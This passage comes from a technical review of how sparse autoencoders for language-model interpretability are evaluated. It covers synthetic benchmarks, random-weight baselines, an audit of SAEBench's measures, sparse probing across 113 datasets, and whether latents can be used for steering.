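The recovery principle doesn't guarantee that a large share of latents will recur. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width. A dictionary 256 times as wide is guaranteed to contain only 16 times as many atoms, so the guaranteed share falls by a factor of 16. SAEs recovered far more than the guarantee in simulations, but a falling share is still compatible with the theory, as is Leask and colleagues' finding that small dictionaries are incomplete.

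The results on K are harder to reconcile. Peng and colleagues need K to be large enough for atoms to separate, but in the seed experiments a larger K made latents less stable. One possible explanation is that stable latents aren't necessarily correct. An SAE with too small a K could learn the same wrong mixtures with every seed, while a larger K allows many dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. Some of the stability of L1 SAEs would then come from a penalty that consistently selects one solution, whether or not it is correct.

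The studies also used different data. Peng and colleagues used embeddings, which each summarise a whole text, while the seed experiments used the activations of single tokens inside a language model. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on such activations. A direct test would train SAEs on a language model's residual stream at many widths, with several seeds for each and plenty of data, raising K with the width. If the atomic theory is right, latents of a given frequency that fail to recur at one width should begin to recur at a larger one, which won't happen if SAEs diverge with scale.

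## Tests against known features and random baselines

The most direct test of an SAE would compare its dictionary with the language model's true features, but no complete list of them exists. Training does not record which concepts the model's weights represent, and a probe can only confirm concepts that someone thought to label. Researchers therefore score SAEs on tasks a good dictionary should do well, such as isolating a labelled concept, and assume that these scores reflect how many true features the SAE has found.

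Researchers can check this assumption in two ways. They can make synthetic activations from features they chose themselves, so they know which features an SAE should find. They can also deliberately weaken an SAE, for example by fixing half of its weights at random values, and see whether its scores fall.

### A large synthetic benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* because they considered earlier toy models too small and unrealistic for comparing designs. It has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions. A program makes each activation in four steps:

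1. It draws the features that are present. The most common appear on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%, with weak correlations between them.
2. It applies a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which each feature has up to four "children". A child can be present only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be present at a time (an animal can be a dog or a bird, but not both).
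3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, which also depends on the strength of its parent.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector.

The true L0 is 34. On average, a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with that of its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about this crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect any real SAE to have fewer latents than the model has features.

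The benchmark scores the dictionary and the firing of the latents separately. For the dictionary, it pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. The average similarity of the pairs is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC).

The test of when latents fire compares each latent with the feature that best matches it. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a feature is present on 160 inputs and its latent fires on 100 inputs, 80 of which contain the feature, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62.

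Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, since a latent that fires more readily catches more weak appearances of its feature but also more interference. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, plotted both scores for 35 such SAEs. In four of the designs F1 fell steadily as L0 rose, and in Matryoshka SAEs it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC stayed level or rose slightly. So even when the features are known, the best L0 depends on whether one wants accurate directions or accurate detectors. (For detection, one would expect it to be below 34, because three-quarters of the features have no latent.)

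No SAE had an F1 above about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but explained relatively little of the variance, probably because of the feature hierarchy, which encourages absorption in ordinary SAEs. Matryoshka training keeps the general latents firing, which uses up part of the sparsity budget and worsens the full reconstruction.

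The benchmark may also suit Matryoshka SAEs unusually well. Their inner dictionaries had 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, the same as the numbers of features on the top three levels of the hierarchy. Nobody could match the sizes this closely to the features of a language model. However, Matryoshka SAEs also performed best when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper and narrower.

### Matching pursuit SAEs

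A matching pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time over K steps, without a separate encoder. Each selection is made to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. Unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, it doesn't revise earlier values, and it can select the same latent twice. It should have a smaller amortisation gap than a one-step encoder.

In *SynthSAEBench*, matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As the overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, but matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their MCC and F1 fell.

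For example, suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) but no latent for a third feature, (0.6, 0.8). When only the third feature is present, matching pursuit chooses the second latent with a value of 0.8 and then the first with a value of 0.6. The reconstruction is perfect, but both active latents stand for features that are absent. An ordinary encoder with a threshold of 1 would leave both latents off, which makes the reconstruction worse but correctly indicates that neither feature is present. In the benchmark, 12,288 features have no latent, so there are many opportunities for this kind of error.

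This result supports Bricken and colleagues' reason for keeping the encoder weak. It doesn't rule out every stronger encoder, because the matching pursuit SAEs in this test always ran all K selection steps, even when the later steps could only fit noise.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE design and training are the bottleneck, since the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction in their tests. But an SAE with a quarter as many latents as there are features can't recover them all, and mixing features lowers its squared error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and regard recovering features cleanly with a narrow SAE as the problem to solve.

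### Features of unequal frequency

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. An average of 20 features were present at a time, with no correlations or hierarchy among them. They gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number present. They counted a feature as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

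When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK), yet explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in one of every 16 inputs and the rarest in about one of every 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

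Weighting the features by frequency helps explain these percentages. The most common 8% of features in this distribution account for about 55% of all appearances, so an SAE can reconstruct a good deal while missing the other 92%. The most common 43% account for nearly 99% of appearances, so TopK comes close to succeeding at describing typical inputs, but not at finding rare concepts.

It isn't clear which design is best at recovering features. Korznikov and colleagues also tested designs on *SynthSAEBench*, scoring them by the average similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent. TopK scored highest (0.64 at K = 20 and 0.83 at K = 100) and Matryoshka lowest (0.31 and 0.38). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test plain TopK, had found Matryoshka best. The two teams matched latents to features differently, and Shi and colleagues point out that recovery scores depend on the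 matching method. The two teams' training settings also differed, which may matter more, because the different matching methods don't obviously explain why the ranking reversed.

### Why small toy models succeed

In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE with the right L0 learned every feature exactly. The larger tests are harder in several ways:

- **The features are more crowded.** One typical small set-up, in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), has 100 features in 50 dimensions, or two per dimension. *SynthSAEBench* has 21 per dimension and Korznikov and colleagues' model has 32.
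- **Many features are rare.** In the small models, each feature appears often enough for a latent to learn it. A latent for a feature that appears once in 300,000 inputs gets very little training, and reduces the average error by very little.
- **There may be too few latents.** This applies to *SynthSAEBench*, where some mixing is unavoidable at any L0.

Korznikov and colleagues' model is an extreme case of crowding. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, L1 minimisation stops working at roughly 100 / (2 ln 32) ≈ 14 active features, even if the dictionary is known, and their inputs have 20 active features. A language model has thousands of dimensions, so its limit would be far higher.

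Despite the crowding, TopK found 99.9% of the directions when the features were equally common, but only 43% when their frequencies were unequal. Nothing else changed, so the unequal frequencies must have caused the drop. For the other three designs, crowding alone was enough to prevent recovery.

### SAEBench

Without known features, one can at least test an SAE in several different ways. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs:

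| Measure | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace the model's activation with the reconstruction and see how well the model still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a labelled concept on the one, two or five most relevant latents |
| Absorption | Measure how much of a "starts with S" feature other latents have taken over |
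| RAVEL | Copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and check that the model changes the country of Paris but not its language |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a profession classifier on data where profession and gender coincide, then switch off the latents for gender and see if it improves |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off the latents for one profession and check that only that profession's classifier gets worse |
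| Unlearning | Suppress latents for dangerous biology and check that the model loses only that knowledge |

The main finding is that a better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction doesn't reliably improve the other scores. The clearest example is Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but, at typical L0 values, did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Increasing the width generally improved reconstruction and interpretability but, as in Bussmann and colleagues' tests, made most designs other than Matryoshka worse at separating concepts.

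These results are for Gemma 2 2B. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR, perhaps because the model represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

The best L0 varied by measure. Interpretability was often better at low L0, while RAVEL and TPP scores were best at values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. This is somewhat lower than the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated from decoder similarity in the same model, but a compromise between eight measures need not be the L0 that gives the most accurate dictionary.

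### SAEs with random parts

If these measures detect true features, an SAE that cannot learn them should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B under three kinds of restriction:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder can still learn when to use each one.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder rows are random and never change. The SAE can still learn the dictionary and how large a row's weighted sum must be before its latent fires.
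- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The encoder trains normally, and the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The restricted SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which is the RAVEL test. However, these comparisons don't all use the same baseline. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. With BatchTopK and an L0 of 160, no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything:

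| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison in another layer of Gemma and one layer of Llama 3 8B, with three training runs each. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. So training the whole SAE helps, but often by surprisingly little.

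#### What the baselines can still learn

Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only information about when latents fire, which depends on the encoder. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder with 73,728 rows, and the probing test picks the best latent for each concept, so a good score is weak evidence about the quality of the dictionary. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test for these two measures, and SAEs with frozen encoders score worse. Only about 30% of their latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

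The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its latents can still point quite strongly towards a feature. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the region open to any latent. This is correct, but a latent can represent much of a feature without matching it exactly. Their own results with tighter limits suggest that this freedom matters:

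| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest cosine with a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 43% | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73% | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 79% | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 85% | 0.72 |

The frozen SAE explains less variance here than in the previous table, where its random directions followed the overall spread of Gemma's activations. Most of the improvement in editing score over a frozen dictionary comes from letting the directions change slightly, which suggests that the learned part of each direction accounts for much of the score. Korznikov and colleagues instead emphasise how little the score changes between limits of 0.80 and 0.95.

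The editing test is also less informative in other layers. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance but still scored 0.49, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE. This small difference mostly shows that the test can barely distinguish a useful SAE from a useless one.

Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. Trained SAEs may still be better than random ones, since the baselines weren't fully random and each learned a large part of its weights from 500 million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They also found that restricted TopK SAEs were competitive with trained ones, so TopK's advantage on synthetic data may not carry over to language models.

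*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes a related test that randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs for trained Pythia models.

### An audit of the benchmark

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its overall quality measures. One was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. As part of the audit, he damaged a published Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. He shuffled its decoder, so that each latent had another latent's direction, and he replaced its weights with random ones while keeping L0 the same.

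| Measure | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three measures cannot detect a completely scrambled dictionary. They do detect random weights, but without a random SAE for comparison, a probing accuracy of 0.74 could easily be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result.

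#### The measures that fail

SCR and TPP detect both kinds of damage but are poor at ranking trained SAEs. Chanin tested them on the 35 *SynthSAEBench* SAEs and a "perfect" SAE built from the true features. TPP at its standard setting, which switches off 10 latents, had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03). SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. When SCR switched off 500 latents, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. This may be because a good SAE represents the unwanted concept with only a few latents, so most of the 500 represent other things the classifier may need.

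In Gemma 2 2B, both scores also fell during training when the tests switched off 500 latents, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin recommends against using either measure. Without them, three of the five SAEBench results in favour of Matryoshka SAEs remain, those on absorption, RAVEL and probing.

#### The smallest difference to trust

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable measure, probably because it uses many datasets and chooses its classifier settings by cross-validation. To measure the noise in each score, he ran every test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If the standard deviation of the five scores is s, the difference between two scores, each from a single run, has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so a difference is significant at the 95% level only if it exceeds 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.9s.

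| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

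By this standard, a single run of one-latent sparse probing could not distinguish the frozen decoder's 0.69 from the trained SAE's 0.72. Part of that near-tie may come from a noisy test. Averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s. (Chanin gives 1.6s, which doesn't follow from his formula.)

These thresholds account only for the noise from repeating a test on the same SAE. Comparing two designs also requires retraining, which adds noise. Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each and computed 34 scores for them. Only seven scores clearly distinguished the versions: four basic ones such as the mean squared error, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL. On nine others, including SCR at its standard setting, a different version scored best for each random start.

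Chanin could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability against known features, because both need real text or a real model. Sparse probing tracked MCC on the synthetic data, but it was often too easy. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

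## Whether sparse features capture what probes read

Concepts in real text are harder to test than synthetic features, because nobody knows whether the model has a feature that matches, say, "the user wants to do harm". A linear probe can often read such a concept from the activation anyway. When it can, researchers can test whether one SAE latent, or a small set of them, lets them read the concept about as well, and whether this still works on texts unlike those used to choose the latents.

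If SAEs usually passed this test, that would be good evidence that their latents correspond to concepts the model represents. But the results so far are mostly negative. This could have several explanations, some less damaging to SAEs than others.

### k-sparse probing

A k-sparse probe is a classifier that may use only k latents. (This k is separate from the SAE's own budget K.) Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained theirs as follows:

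1. Collect texts with yes-or-no labels, such as headlines that did or did not appear on a newspaper's front page.
2. Run the language model on each text and save the activation at the last token, by which point the model has read the whole text.
3. Pass each activation through the SAE's encoder to get the value of every latent.
4. For each latent, compare its average value on the "yes" texts with its average on the "no" texts. Keep the k latents with the largest difference in either direction.
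5. Fit a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability, on those k values alone.
6. Score the classifier on new texts.

The score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Step 4 is crude because it ignores how much a latent varies within each group. Suppose one latent averages 10 on "yes" texts and 9 on "no" texts but varies widely within both groups, while another is always 0.8 on "yes" texts and 0 on "no" texts. Step 4 ranks the first higher because its averages differ by 1 rather than 0.8, although the second separates the texts perfectly. One alternative is to select latents using an L1 penalty. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got similar results with both methods, so the choice may not matter much.

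### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to do worse than ordinary probes when good labels are plentiful, because an SAE's code leaves out some of the information in the activation. They hoped SAE probes would do better on small or messy datasets. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights and can easily fit accidental patterns in such data, whereas a probe that uses a handful of meaningful latents might not.

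"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" used 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising the names of basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary probes did best, and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. Each SAE probe used only 16 or 128 of these latents.

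The researchers used a "quiver of arrows" test to see whether SAE probes would help someone who already has other methods. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations (such as logistic regression and small neural networks), picked the one with the best score on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. Selecting on validation data prevented them from choosing an SAE probe because it did well on the test data.

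In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding methods can lower the test score because one of them is more likely to do well on the validation data by luck. That doesn't explain the whole result, since the best SAE probe also scored lower on average than the best ordinary one when the two were compared directly.

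The harder conditions gave similar results:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped at random | No average gain |
| Different kinds of text | Eight datasets with, for example, translated test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

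In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

The clearest failure was in recognising the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", does not mention this limitation.

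Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the probes' drop in AUC on shifted texts. They had a language model rank the eight latents in a probe by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, but lowered it on a third. The gains were small compared with the original drop.

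SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while width made almost no difference. The L0 result is consistent with smaller models, where probing performance peaked near an L0 of 200. Across eight SAE designs, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that take each latent's highest value over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the share of cases in which SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token, through a learned weighting. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels describe this as a recurring pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared once they found a stronger baseline.

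One fair objection to the study is that it used only a single layer. A reader of *Takeaways* argued that a few latents in another layer might represent the concept, and that an ordinary probe works better on a badly chosen layer because it can combine many weak signals. Someone who replied accepted the principle but expected the effect to be small.

### Judging whether a question can be answered

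Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept than "living room", whether the text accompanying a question contains its answer. They selected latents and trained probes on about 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. In layer 31 of Gemma 2, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%.

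They then tested the same latents and probes on other kinds of question. Several latents and the probe did well on equations, some of which lacked a value needed to solve them. A few latents matched the probe on another set of reading questions. A few also did well on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents failed on yes-or-no questions. Combining more latents raised accuracy on SQuAD, but the combinations transferred no better than the best single latent.

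Heindrich and colleagues also found latents that worked well on the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them. They conclude that good latents exist and that the standard search misses them. They may be overestimating the SAE. A latent that can only be found with labelled questions about celebrities may represent something about celebrities instead of answerability in general. With 131,000 latents to choose from, a few would also fit any one dataset by chance. The linear probe didn't transfer reliably either, so the model may have no general direction for answerability in these layers.

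### Dictionaries built from labels

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used the same kind of name-completion task as Cunningham and colleagues. GPT-2 Small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model relies on three attributes of such sentences: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

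With these labels, one can build a dictionary by averaging. The direction for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. The reconstruction is then

activation ≈ overall average + u(recipient) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

where each u is the direction for that attribute's value. To change the recipient from Mary to Alex inside the model, one subtracts the direction for Mary and adds the one for Alex. The edit works if the model then gives the same next word as it does with the real activation from a sentence about Alex.

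This dictionary passed the team's tests, so the team used it as a standard for SAEs. They trained some SAEs only on sentences from the task and others on general web text. Only the SAEs trained on task sentences preserved the information that the model needs to pick the right name.

In the editing test, each edit could remove one SAE latent and add another. SAEs with an L1 penalty did clearly worse than the dictionary built from labels. Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs came close to it, particularly when the procedure could pick the latents that brought the activation nearest to its target. SAEs with frozen random dictionaries did much worse, so the learned directions mattered here.

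An SAE can therefore find roughly what could be found with labels when its training data contain little else. The TopK SAEs had K = 3, which matches the three attributes, and someone who can choose the data and K this well already knows most of what the SAE would find. The SAEs trained on general text are more like the ones people download, but their reported results come from the L1 design, so it's unclear how well a newer design would do.

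### Where the rest of the concept could be

Let w be the weights of a linear probe and e the SAE's reconstruction error. The activation is exactly the decoder bias plus the active directions plus the error, so the probe's reading splits up in the same way:

w · x = w · b_d + Σ zᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · e

The first term on the right is a constant. The second adds up what each latent contributes, and the third is what the error contributes. If a probe works on the activation but not on any small set of latents, the concept could lie in the error or be spread over many latents. The SAE may also never have learned a latent for the concept, or the probe may read something the model doesn't use. Several of these can be true at once.

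#### In the reconstruction error

The direct test is to train one probe on the activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. Smith and colleagues did this for harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B. Their training data combined harmful and harmless requests, some with "jailbreak" text designed to get around a model's refusals. The data also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. They tested transfer on other datasets and other jailbreaks.

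A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.999 even on these unfamiliar texts. With the SAE reconstructions, the AUC was 0.002 lower on texts like the training data and 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar ones. The SAE therefore discards some of what makes the probe robust.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of an SAE's error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Another linear fit predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Shrinkage explains little of this, because the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation.

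The part of an SAE's error that a linear function of the activation can predict should contain features that have no latent yet. If the SAE has no latent for some direction, the activation's component along that direction always ends up in the error, so a linear function predicts it perfectly. If the SAE has a latent for that direction that fires only above a threshold, the component ends up in the error when it is weak but not when it is strong, and a linear function fits this badly.

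Two results support this. The predictable share was smaller in wider SAEs, which have latents for more features. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points easier to interpret. These differences are modest.

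In the middle layers, the unpredictable part shrank when L0 rose but stayed about the same size as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, so widening SAEs alone will probably not remove it. Replacing the encoder with a more thorough search hardly changed it. Engels and colleagues did not look for labelled concepts in either part. Their results show that concepts could be hidden there, but the evidence that one was comes from the harmful-intent probes.

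#### Spread over many latents

Suppose that 100 independent latents each separate the "yes" texts from the "no" texts by 0.3 standard deviations. Adding up k of them gives a separation of 0.3 × √k. If the values follow a normal distribution, the AUC is Φ(separation / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| Latents used | Separation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
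| 100 | 3.0 | 0.98 |

A probe on the activation could use information from all 100 latents at once and perform very well, even if the best single latent seemed almost useless. Real latents are usually zero and often correlated, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

This seems to be common. On almost all of the 113 datasets, the AUC kept rising as k went from 1 to 512, usually smoothly. On a few it jumped at a particular k, which suggests that the selection step had ranked one decisive latent too low. In the harmful-intent study, no single latent could fit even the training data, but about 20 together could.

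Splitting and absorption would both have this effect. If "living room" has separate latents for different languages, a probe built on latents chosen using English text will miss the French one. But the spreading of a concept across latents can't be the only problem, because the probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar texts and still did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones.

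#### No latent for the concept

Korznikov and colleagues found on synthetic data that SAEs can reconstruct well and still miss most features. Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs lacked latents for harmful intent because the training data contained no replies from a chat model. Further training on chat data closed about half of the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe, so missing or poorly formed latents were probably part of the problem.

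If a concept has no latent of its own, other latents can together approximate its direction, so the concept does not always end up in the error. The result looks the same as a concept spread over many latents. One way to tell the difference would be to train a wider SAE and see whether a single good latent appears. In the 113-dataset study, width hardly mattered, which suggests that a shortage of latents was not the main problem there. However, wider SAEs also have more absorption, which could have cancelled out the benefit of the extra latents.

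#### A correlate that the model does not use

An SAE that lacks a feature has failed only if the model has that feature. Probes learn whatever separates the two groups of texts, including accidents of data collection. In one of the 113 datasets, texts written by ChatGPT ended in a full stop more often than texts by people. A latent that mostly fires on punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82 on this dataset, and ordinary logistic regression learned the same cue. Another latent, whose description mentions only strings of numbers, identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78.

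The harmful-intent probe still worked when both the datasets and the jailbreaks changed, which would be unlikely if it relied on an accidental clue. The answerability probe often failed to transfer, so it is more likely to rely on one.

### Reading a concept and changing the output

To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the activation along it. Doing this to push the model's text towards a concept is called steering. The label-built directions for names passed such a test, but latents often fail, even when they fire on exactly the right texts.

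In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that detect something in the input from latents that promote something in the output. For each latent, they list the 20 tokens that would rank highest if the model converted the latent's direction straight into a prediction. The *input score* is the share of the latent's strongest trigger tokens that appear in this list. The *output score* measures how far the listed tokens rise in the model's predictions when the researchers amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

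Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma 2, input scores were high in the early layers and output scores were high in the late ones. One early latent fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but an output score near zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A late latent with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

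This affects how to read AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which SAEs steered badly. Its creators had chosen latents by what they respond to. Arad and colleagues ran the test again on Gemma 2 9B and discarded latents with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| A steering direction trained with labels (ReFT-r1) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
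| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it came before they applied the filter. The filter itself raised the score over their own unfiltered run by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. It also seems to drop concepts whose latents don't steer. If so, the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the other rows. Asking the model still works about twice as well.

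*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the latents most correlated with a behavior are not the best for steering. Latents with directions close to a probe's direction tended to steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. This fits the idea that splitting spreads a concept over several latents, and suggests that a probe can help find them.

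A latent's effect depends on which later parts of the model respond to it. In a May 2026 update from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of later layers. Both fire on the word "green", favour green-related output tokens and are active when the model has to name the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

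The model uses both features, but for different questions. The first connects to later features for color names, including one that makes the model say "green". The second connects to later features for hex codes, the numbers that represent colors in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

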